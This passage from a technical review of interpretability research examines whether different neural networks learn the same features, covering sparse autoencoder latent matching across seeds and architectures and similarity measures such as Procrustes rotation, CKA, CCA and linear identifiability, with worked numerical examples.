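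Any threshold for calling two units "the same" can also give inconsistent results. The correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their lists of activations, after each list's mean is subtracted. If A's list is 40 degrees from B's and B's is 40 degrees from C's, then A's can be 80 degrees from C's, which gives correlations of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.17. With a threshold of 0.7, A is the same as B and B is the same as C, but A is not the same as C. If the first two pairs were truly the same, the third would be too, so passing the threshold shows only that two units are similar. The share of features that pass depends partly on where the researcher sets the threshold.

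### Neurons in networks that differ only in seed

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared individual neurons across networks in *Convergent Learning*. Gurnee and colleagues summarise this line of work as finding that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not identical basis vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues' figure of 1% to 5% comes from activation correlation. They ran 100 million tokens through their five GPT-2 models, and for each neuron in one model they found the most highly correlated neuron in each of the other four. For a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged across the four models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, though they say no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%.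 In GPT-2 small, 4.16% did.

Neurons that passed usually had similar correlations in all four of the other models. Across all neurons, the best correlation in the model where it was highest was on average only 0.049 above that in the model where it was lowest. Universal neurons tend to fire rarely and strongly, and most have a clear interpretation. For example, one fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

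The low percentage is better evidence about neurons than about features. If networks spread most features over many neurons, two networks could share all their features and still have few matching neurons. Testing this requires comparing directions in activation space, which sparse autoencoders are used to find.

### SAE latents in a transformer and in Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared SAE latents across two architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer with 12 layers. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and no attention. Each of its layers carries information from token to token in a running state. Both models learned from the same text collection, the Pile, and split text into the same tokens. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of each model. They then ran 1 million tokens through both models and, for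 each Pythia latent, found the highest correlation with any of Mamba's 589,824 latents.

The average was 0.681. Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity would have less than a 1% chance of averaging above 0.196. Over 55% of Pythia's latents had a counterpart above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Individual neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.291 against a random baseline of 0.078. Matching latents also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a latent in Pythia's layer 5 usually had its counterpart around Mamba's layer 10.

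Wang and colleagues also measured how much agreement to expect by comparing Pythia with another Pythia model trained from a different seed, and by comparing two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. The table gives the average best correlation in six of their settings.

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Pythia and another Pythia | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
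| SAEs with twice as many latents | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SAEs with twice the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Tested on computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

(A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.)

The last column matters most for universality. In the main experiment, the score for Pythia and Mamba falls 0.319 short of a perfect 1, but the score for two sets of SAEs on a single network falls 0.194 short. So about 61% of the shortfall appears even when the network is the same. In the other settings the proportion is between 59% and 77%. Using a different seed for the network lowers the score by another 0.081 in the main experiment, and changing the architecture lowers it by 0.044 more. The change of architecture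 has a surprisingly small effect, though this breakdown is rough because the sources of disagreement need not add up.

The small gap between architectures also depends on the test data and the direction of the search. Testing on code instead of general text raises the score for Pythia and Mamba by 0.064, which is more than the 0.044 gap between Mamba's score and the second Pythia's. When the search starts from Mamba's latents and looks for counterparts in Pythia, the average is 0.74, higher than the 0.725 between the two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues explain this by Mamba's larger share of simple, low-level features, which are easier to match. With RWKV, which combines recurrent and transformer designs, the average is 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV and 0.49 in the other direction. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore not enough to rank architectures by how similar their features are.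 The order of the three columns is more trustworthy because it is the same in every row.

### Why a low correlation is hard to interpret

Wang and colleagues found that, among matched pairs, scores near 1 mostly belong to very simple latents, such as those that fire on a single token. More complex latents typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues explain the lower scores in the same way as the example of units A and C. Two latents can respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different instances of it. For example, the latents in one pair both fire on the phrase "more or less" and correlate at 0.83. Those in another pair both respond to books and other works but correlate at only 0.36.

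They tested this impression by asking GPT-4o to rate the complexity of latents based on the text that activated them most strongly. The simpler a Pythia latent was, the better its match tended to be, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia. Latents with a best correlation below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise from training.

To partly correct for complexity, which should lower both scores, Wang and colleagues subtracted each latent's score with the second Pythia from its score with Mamba. The two scores differed by less than 0.05 for more than 60% of latents, and for 90% the difference fell between −0.23 and 0.07. But they could not identify any feature that only one of the architectures has, because a low score might come from such a feature or from a complex feature that both models have. In practice, activation correlation is much better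 at confirming that two features are the same than at showing that they are different.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Comparing SAE latents makes sense only if an SAE finds the features that a network has. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested this by training several SAEs on one network, using the same data in the same order and changing only their random starting weights.

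Because all these SAEs read the same activation vectors, their latents' directions share coordinates, and Paulo and Belrose could compare them without using the latents' responses. They matched latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. This threshold is far above chance. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it.

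Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. An earlier post by EleutherAI, both researchers' group, gave 53% for what it describes as the same Pythia setup, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution. The post also reports results for a laxer rule, which ignored the cosines and required only that the two matchings agree. Over 30% of latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents still failed it.

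The share of unmatched latents falls slowly as more SAEs are added. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to this decline and found that it levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many SAEs were added.

Many of the unshared latents score poorly when a language model tries to describe what activates them, but some have clear descriptions, so they can't all be dismissed as noise. One latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model could tell with 87% accuracy which passages activate it. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Someone who trained only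 the second SAE would not have found this feature.

Agreement depends heavily on how researchers build the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and more overlap with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on total activity overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found over 90% of latents shared between seeds on GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries and ReLU. One of these, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), nevertheless argued against treating latents as basic units. Latents change with the size of the dictionary, and a second SAE trained on the latents of the first can split them into more specific parts. Agreement between seeds is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found a network's basic features, because the method itself could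 produce the agreement.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations, not a universal list of the features the network uses. They attribute this to the training objective, which has many local optima, so different starting weights lead to different solutions.

### The ceiling on agreement between networks

Agreement between two analyses of one network sets a ceiling for agreement between two networks. Suppose 40% of SAE latents match between two language models. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 42% of their latents, the match between models is almost as high as the match within one, so the 40% is little evidence against universality. If two SAEs on the same model share 90%, the 40% points to different features.

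Each network needs its own ceiling, because SAEs may be more repeatable on one than on the other. Wang and colleagues report a ceiling only for Pythia, so part of the gap between Pythia and Mamba could come from SAEs being less repeatable on Mamba. A ceiling also applies only to the method and measure used to compute it. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of features matched one-to-one by direction, so it can't serve as a ceiling for an average of best correlations.

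SAEs that start from the same weights are not independent attempts to find a network's features, so comparing them can make the ceiling on feature matching look higher than it is. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a 2024 study that matched SAE latents across neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the study started from the same random seed, and they think the positive result probably depends on this.

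### How much data a repeatable dictionary needs

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked whether more training data would make SAE dictionaries more similar. They trained SAEs on three language models, using activations from 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens and the same number of training steps. They compared the smaller runs with the 500-million-token run using Paulo and Belrose's matching method.

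For BatchTopK SAEs (a TopK variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs) on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched latents rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 41.1% and 47.3%. The quality of the reconstructions hardly changed. Ghosh and colleagues measured this quality by how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructed activations, on a scale where 1 means no loss. For the BatchTopK SAEs, the runs with 5 million and 500 million tokens differed by an average of 0.007. Two dictionaries can therefore preserve a model's behavior almost equally well while sharing almost no latents by this measure.

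The share of latents that count as matched depends heavily on the threshold. For BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the run with 50 million tokens shares 62% of its latents with the reference at a cosine threshold of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7. Even at 5 million tokens on Gemma, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of latents, though most of these partners were not close. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of a loosely matched pair in which one latent responds to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code, so lower thresholds can also match latents that represent different features.

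The study compares each smaller run with a single 500-million-token run. Without a second run of that size from another seed, it is hard to say how far 28.9% falls short of what is possible. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, such as 2782. With at least 16,384 latents, even one such match would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. If the weights were shared, independent runs would probably agree less than these figures suggest.

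Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it and one trained on all of it will converge to the same latents. The two most demanding conditions are that training gets close to the best possible solution and that all the best solutions contain the same latents, apart from their order. More data cannot help if either condition fails. The first would fail if there were many local optima, as Paulo and Belrose suspect, and the second would fail if several different dictionaries were equally good.

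### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer Paulo and Belrose in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, varying only the starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

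On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were close to this average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Roughly half the latents were stable and a tenth unstable. One table in the paper gives 52.2% and 9.8%, while another gives 44.7% and 8.0% for what appears to be the same setting.

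The average of 75% is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies examined different models and different parts of those models, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match. Using one-to-one rather than many-to-one matching explains little of the difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to the Hungarian algorithm, they got almost the same set of matched latents, and Paulo and Belrose report the same result from their own check.

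Stable and unstable latents respond to different things. In automatically generated descriptions, the word "substring" appears for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appears for 4.1% of unstable latents and 32.0% of stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words starting with "wr", whereas a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could sort latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

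Stable latents also contribute more to the reconstruction than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen latents from each group and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), the researchers switched off four times as many of them, which removed about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it substantially. GPT-2's ability to predict the next token followed the same pattern when it ran on the damaged reconstructions.

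This reply is reassuring if the aim is to describe most of what a network does, but less so if the aim is to find rare features. A latent that fires on one token in 500 has little effect on average loss, even if it matters a great deal on that token.

The proportion of unstable latents also varies widely. With 16,384 latents, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% at layer 10, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Increasing the dictionary to 65,536 latents lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but a larger dictionary raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less therefore does not always hold. Longer training reduced the unstable share in the main setting, but it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

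SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on activity had almost no unstable latents, 0.3% in one case, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues got around this trade-off by pooling the latents of many runs, removing duplicates and building a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance, but some of its latents had drifted towards less repeatable directions, presumably because these helped with reconstruction.

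### The same plane, described differently

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents don't reappear in other runs, even if they help with reconstruction, because different runs find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen.

Suppose part of a network's activity lies in a plane. One SAE describes it with three latents whose decoder directions point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct any vector in the plane perfectly, and three is the fewest latents that can do so, since latents can't have negative activity. The first SAE represents a vector of length 1 at 60 degrees with two latents, those at 0 and 120 degrees, each with activity 1, while the second uses only its latent at 60 degrees.

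No latent in one SAE has a close counterpart in the other. The nearest directions are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7. The latents' responses don't match closely either. If the vectors all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and each SAE uses only as much activity as it needs to rebuild them, the highest correlation between a latent in one SAE and a latent in the other is about 0.44. By either criterion, the SAEs would seem to have found entirely different features, although they describe the same plane equally well.

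Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic version of this problem in which they knew the true features. They made up 100 feature directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were generic, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. They made each activation vector by adding up the directions of eight randomly chosen features, then trained TopK SAEs on these vectors from many seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true features less well. As a group, though, these latents covered subspaces that were clearly more similar across runs than chance would predict.

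Gerasimov and colleagues had put the 20 features in the plane themselves, so the features were real, but the SAEs still failed to agree on them. This weakens the inference from Paulo and Belrose's results that a network lacks definite features when SAEs disagree. But a network that used the plane as a whole, with no special directions in it, could produce the same disagreement, so disagreement does not show that definite features exist either.

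Some evidence suggests that real unstable latents behave this way. In GPT-2, their decoder directions occupy fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues measure this with effective rank, which counts dimensions according to how evenly a set of vectors uses them. The effective rank was 59% to 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main dimensions used by one SAE's unstable latents also captured the unstable latents of another SAE nearly as well as its own.

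But 59% of 768 is about 450 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. Any fixed 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the squared length of a random vector, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. All 96 SAEs also learned from the same activation vectors, which may draw even arbitrary latents towards the same dimensions. A more specific test supports the idea better. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their decoder directions, then applied it to another SAE. It did almost as well there, with an F1 score of around 0.7. F1 combines the share of unstable latents that the classifier finds with the share of the latents it labels unstable that really are. Labelling every latent unstable would score around 0.2. Unstable latents therefore tend to occupy a region that recurs from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues add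 that this does not prove that every unstable latent arises from different divisions of a shared subspace.

If some do, the unit that recurs is a subspace, and counting matched latents will underestimate how much two networks have in common. Two networks could use the same plane for the same kind of information while their SAEs represent it with latents that fail every pairwise test. Gerasimov and colleagues could compare subspaces directly because all their SAEs were trained on one network's activations. Two different networks have different coordinates, so comparing their subspaces first requires a map from one network's activation vectors to the other's.

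## Features matched after a transformation: permutation, rotation, linear map

Two networks may encode the same information in different coordinates. If so, some transformation maps one network's activation vectors onto the other's, and two features could count as the same if it maps one to the other. The strictness of this criterion depends on which transformations one allows.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, state the idea precisely. Let a(x) be network A's activation vector for input x and b(x) network B's. Choose a group G of transformations. The two representations are equivalent if a single member T of the group satisfies

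b(x) = T a(x) for every input x.

A group contains the transformation that changes nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in sequence. So every representation is equivalent to itself, equivalence works in both directions, and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Correlation thresholds could not guarantee this last property. Representations therefore fall into separate equivalence classes, and a transformation in the group can turn any representation into any other in its class.

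### From identical coordinates to identical information

The table lists five groups, from the strictest to the most permissive.

| Allowed transformations | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| None (identity only) | Every coordinate |
| Permutations | Each neuron's activations, though not its position in the list |
| Rotations | Lengths, angles and distances between activation vectors |
| Invertible linear maps | What a linear readout can compute |
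| All invertible maps | Which inputs produce different vectors, and so the information about the input |

Each group contains the ones above it. Two networks that match after a permutation also match after a rotation, because a permutation is a rotation, but the reverse is not always true. Researchers usually subtract each network's mean activation vector before comparing, which removes any constant shift.

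An invertible linear map M preserves linear readouts because the next layer's weights can compensate for it. If the dot product of w with the activation vector a(x) gives a feature's value, the dot product of (M⁻¹)ᵀw with M a(x) gives the same value. For example, if M doubles the first coordinate, the activation vector (2, 1) becomes (4, 1) and the readout direction (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), so the dot product is 3 both before and after. Cubing each coordinate is also invertible, but afterwards no linear readout can recover the sum of the two original coordinates.

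In the doubling example, the activation vector got longer along the first coordinate while the reading direction got shorter. An SAE's encoder and decoder directions would therefore change differently under a linear map, and anyone claiming that two features match would have to specify whether they mean the encoder or decoder directions. Under a rotation R, both kinds of direction change in the same way, because (R⁻¹)ᵀ = R.

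### A single direction matches every direction

A rotation can carry any unit vector to any other, so if any rotation is allowed and directions are matched one at a time, all directions are equivalent. Network A's curve direction would then be the same feature as network B's curve direction, B's dog direction, and a direction in B that represents nothing.

The criterion rules anything out only if the same rotation must work for all features and all inputs. Rotations preserve the inner product (dot product) of any two vectors, so the two networks must have the same table of inner products. Conversely, if two lists of vectors have the same table of inner products, some rotation carries one list onto the other. The next table shows three features in the plane, in three networks.

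| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Feature 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Inner product of 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inner product of 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Inner product of 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

A and B pass because a rotation of about 53 degrees carries each of A's three features to its counterpart in B. A and C fail because the only rotation that carries A's features 1 and 2 to their counterparts in C sends feature 3 to (−0.28, 0.96), about 21 degrees from C's feature 3. Any one of A's features can still be rotated onto its counterpart in C if the other two are ignored.

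Two networks can have matching angles between their features without having learned the same features. For example, three features for animals in one network could happen to have the same angles between them as three features for days of the week in another. The features' readings on actual inputs, which are their inner products with the activation vectors, must also match. Suppose an input has the activation vector (2, 1) in network A and (0.4, 2.2) in both B and C. The readings are 2, 1 and 2 in A and B, but 2, 1 and 1.52 in C. Testing only one input can fail to reveal the difference. For an input with the activation vector (1, 2) in A and (−1, 2) in B and C, the readings are 1, 2 and 2.2 in all three networks.

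Linear maps are much more permissive. One linear map sends A's feature 1 to 0.467 times C's feature 1, A's feature 2 to 1.2 times C's feature 2, and A's feature 3 exactly to C's feature 3. A and C are therefore equivalent under linear maps if only the directions of features matter, not their lengths. In a space with d dimensions, a linear map can match almost any d + 1 directions to any other d + 1, so in a stream of 512 coordinates, matching up to 513 features is no evidence that two networks learned the same ones.

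Permutations, by contrast, only reorder coordinates, so even a single direction can fail to match. They can turn (0.6, 0.8, 0) into (0, 0.6, 0.8) but never into (1, 0, 0).

### Finding the best rotation

Real networks never match exactly, so researchers look for the rotation that comes closest. This is the Procrustes fit. Put A's activation vectors for n inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and B's vectors for the same inputs in a matrix B, after subtracting the means. The aim is to find the rotation R that minimises the summed squared error

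‖RA − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(R A Bᵀ).

Rotation doesn't change the length of A's vectors, so only the last term depends on R, and the task is to make that trace as large as possible. Let M = B Aᵀ. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition M = U S Vᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers s₁, s₂ and so on. Then

tr(R A Bᵀ) = tr(R V S Uᵀ) = tr(S Uᵀ R V).

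The matrix UᵀRV is a product of rotations, so it is itself a rotation and none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is the sum of its diagonal entries, each multiplied by the corresponding sᵢ. It is largest when all the diagonal entries equal 1, which makes UᵀRV the identity and gives

R = U Vᵀ.

The following example has four inputs and two coordinates.

| Input | Network A | Network B | A after the best rotation |
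|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0.9, 1.2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (−0.9, −1.2) | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1.6, 1.2) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1.6, −1.2) | (0.8, −0.6) |

The product B Aᵀ is a matrix M with first row (3.6, −3.2) and second row (4.8, 2.4). Its columns are perpendicular and have lengths 6 and 4, so in its decomposition U has the columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), S has 6 and 4 on its diagonal, and V is the identity. The best rotation R is therefore U, the 53-degree rotation again. The squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. B's squared lengths add up to 12.5, so the explained variance is 1 − 2.5/12.5 = 0.8.

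In this example, though, B is A with the first coordinate scaled by 0.75 and the second doubled, then rotated. B is therefore not a rotated copy of A, but a linear map would fit all four inputs perfectly. The Procrustes fit always returns a rotation, even for two matrices of random numbers, so getting one is not evidence that the networks differ by a rotation. Better evidence would be that the rotation explains a high share of the variance and a more flexible map barely improves on it.

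Explained variance should also be measured on inputs that were not used to fit the transformation. In 512 dimensions, ten random unit vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so two such sets have nearly the same inner products and a rotation can nearly align them. By a rough calculation, the best rotation explains about 99% of the variance even though the sets are unrelated, but it would fail on an eleventh pair.

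### Distances between representations

The error that remains after the best fit can serve as a distance between two networks. Williams and colleagues define a family of such distances, which they call generalised shape metrics:

d(A, B) = minimum of ‖TA − B‖ over all T in the group G.

They took the idea from statistical shape analysis, in which two sets of landmarks have the same shape if one can be moved and turned onto the other. They prove that the formula gives a metric if every member of G preserves distances. A metric is zero only for equivalent representations, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C.

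Some popular measures lack these properties. Linear regression is not symmetric. If A has two independent coordinates of equal variance and B has only the first, regression predicts B perfectly from A but explains only half of A's variance from B. Williams and colleagues point out that measures such as CKA and canonical correlation analysis, both described below, are symmetric but violate the triangle inequality.

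If the group consists of permutations, finding the minimum means solving the same assignment problem as in one-to-one matching of neurons. If it consists of rotations, the Procrustes fit gives the minimum. When the networks have different widths, one can add zeros to the shorter vectors. Linear maps don't preserve distances, so Williams and colleagues first rescale each representation until it has the same variance in every direction, a step called whitening, and then look for the best rotation. In the four-input example, whitening makes all eight vectors equally long, and the 53-degree rotation then fits perfectly. Partial whitening gives a continuous range of distances between the rotation-invariant and the linear-invariant one.

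These distances need a lot of data, because networks look more alike than they are when compared on too few inputs. Williams and colleagues found that the rotation-invariant distance for a convolutional layer was still rising when they had used all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

### The case for rotations

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity measure should ignore rotations and overall scale but not other linear maps. It proves that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps becomes useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. With 512 neurons and 512 examples whose activation vectors are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can carry any network's vectors onto any other's, so every pair of networks gets the same score. For some convolutional layers,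 even the full training set has too few examples to avoid this.

More data would solve that problem, but Kornblith and colleagues have another argument that holds however much data there is. A linear map can shrink a high-variance direction and stretch a low-variance one, so a linear-invariant measure ignores how much variance each direction has. They think this variance is meaningful, because gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different starting weights have similar main directions of variation. A linear-invariant measure gives two networks that agree only on their highest-variance directions the same score as two that agree only on their lowest-variance ones.

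Their own measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), ignores only rotations and overall scale:

CKA = ‖B Aᵀ‖² / (‖A Aᵀ‖ × ‖B Bᵀ‖).

CKA gives the same result as taking the inner product of every pair of inputs in each network and comparing the two tables. For the four-input example, it is 52/√(68 × 84.25), or about 0.69. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combination of A's coordinates and the combination of B's that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair uncorrelated with these, and so on, and averages the correlations. It is unaffected by invertible linear maps, and for the same example it gives 1, the maximum.

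To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different starting weights. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 1.4% and 10.6% with two versions of CCA.

This difference did not recur in transformers, where all the measures performed well above chance and a version of CCA was among the best. The test also matches layers rather than features. A measure can identify the right layer from a few dominant directions even if the networks share little else. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 100, and each has 99 other directions with variance 1 that they do not share. CKA is 100²/(100² + 99), or 0.99, although only one direction in a hundred matches. CCA would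 give 0.01. Kornblith and colleagues found that the part two of their classifiers had in common also had far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the last layer before the output, it had about ten, the number of classes.

The same point applies to the "platonic representation hypothesis", the claim of Huh and colleagues that capable networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Yao and Feucht (2024) note in *Universality* that this claim concerns similarities between inputs. Research on "Rosetta neurons", by contrast, looks for individual neurons in different models that respond to the same patterns. Agreement about which inputs are similar corresponds to the rotation row of the table of groups, and agreement between neurons corresponds to the permutation row. Evidence that networks agree about input similarities therefore does not settle whether their individual neurons match.

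Allowing any rotation can also be too permissive. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that shuffling the pixels of an image is a rotation, since it only reorders coordinates, so it leaves CKA unchanged even though it destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional layer relies on. Conversely, deleting irrelevant coordinates is not a rotation, because it can't be inverted, but it may leave everything useful intact. Williams and colleagues address the pixel problem with a separate distance for convolutional layers that permits shifts of the image but not arbitrary shuffling. The right group of transformations therefore depends on what the next layer can undo, which is any rotation in a transformer's residual stream but only reordering and positive rescaling in a ReLU layer.

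### What equal predictions guarantee

One can also ask which transformation must relate two networks that make the same predictions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for a large family of models it is an invertible linear map. In these models, the probability of output y given input x is proportional to

exp(f(x) · g(y)).

For a language model, f(x) is the final activation vector for the text so far, and g(y) is the unembedding of token y, the vector of weights the output layer assigns to it. Roeder and colleagues show that GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT belong to this family.

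The proof is short. Suppose two models with vectors f, g and f′, g′ give every token the same probability in every context. For any two tokens y and z, the ratio of their probabilities is then also the same in both models. Taking logarithms gives

(g(y) − g(z)) · f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(z)) · f′(x).

Take d such pairs of tokens, where d is the length of the vectors, and put the differences g(y) − g(z) into the columns of a matrix L and the differences g′(y) − g′(z) into the columns of L′. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

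f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x),

which is the same linear map for every x.

Roeder and colleagues require L and L′ to be invertible, which they call the diversity condition. This can hold only if the model has at least d + 1 possible outputs. A language model with 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates easily has enough, but an image classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates in its last hidden layer does not.

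Under the theorem, the map between the two models need not be a rotation, because replacing f(x) with M f(x) and g(y) with (M⁻¹)ᵀg(y) leaves every dot product unchanged for any invertible M. In transformers with RMSNorm, however, normalisation restricts the map to a rotation, as it does for the rest of the residual stream. This requires the two models to have equal width and sufficiently varied final activation vectors, and the gains to be folded into the unembeddings first.

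*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different widths and to models that fail the diversity condition. The authors show that the linear map then relates only the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions. Any component of f(x) orthogonal to every difference between unembeddings can vary freely, even nonlinearly. This matters for claims that directions have meanings. In many models, for example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that if this holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same predictions, but only within the part of the space that affects those predictions.

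All these results assume that two models predict exactly the same probabilities. Marconato and colleagues explain why this is unrealistic even for models trained on the same text. A model of limited width may be unable to represent the true distribution. The formula also gives every sequence a nonzero probability, while some sequences never occur in real text. The models must also have the same vocabulary, and the theorem does not cover the layers before the last.

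Two networks can make almost the same predictions even when no linear map relates their activations. Suppose there are five possible next tokens, and in each context only one of them is right. Two networks each use two dimensions. Network A places the tokens' unembeddings at the corners of a pentagon in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and network B places them in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3. Every unembedding has length 20, and in each context the activation vector f(x) has length 1 and points toward the right token's unembedding. Both networks then give the right token a probability of about 99.9998%, so almost no test of their predictions could tell them apart. But no linear map turns A's activation vectors into B's, and if all five tokens are equally common, the best linear map explains none of the variance in B's activations.

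The networks differ in the relative probabilities they give the wrong tokens. When token 1 is right, A gives token 2 about five billion times the probability of token 3, and B does the reverse. The theorem relies on such ratios, but they barely affect a network's loss because the wrong tokens have a combined probability of about 0.0002%. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) uses the same effect in one of its proofs. As a parameter of the unembeddings grows, the probability of the most likely output approaches 1, and that output's contribution to the measured difference between two models approaches 0.

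The pentagon is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that trained language models differ in this way. Roeder and colleagues report that representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training. The theorem alone could not have established this, because it is a finding about how networks learn.

### Why the map has to be restricted

If linear maps are too strict, allowing any invertible map makes the criterion almost empty. Suppose two networks each assign a different activation vector to every input x, a(x) in the first network and b(x) in the second. The map that sends a(x) to b(x) for every x is then invertible, because no two inputs share a vector in either network. This holds even if the networks learned entirely different things or one of them is untrained.

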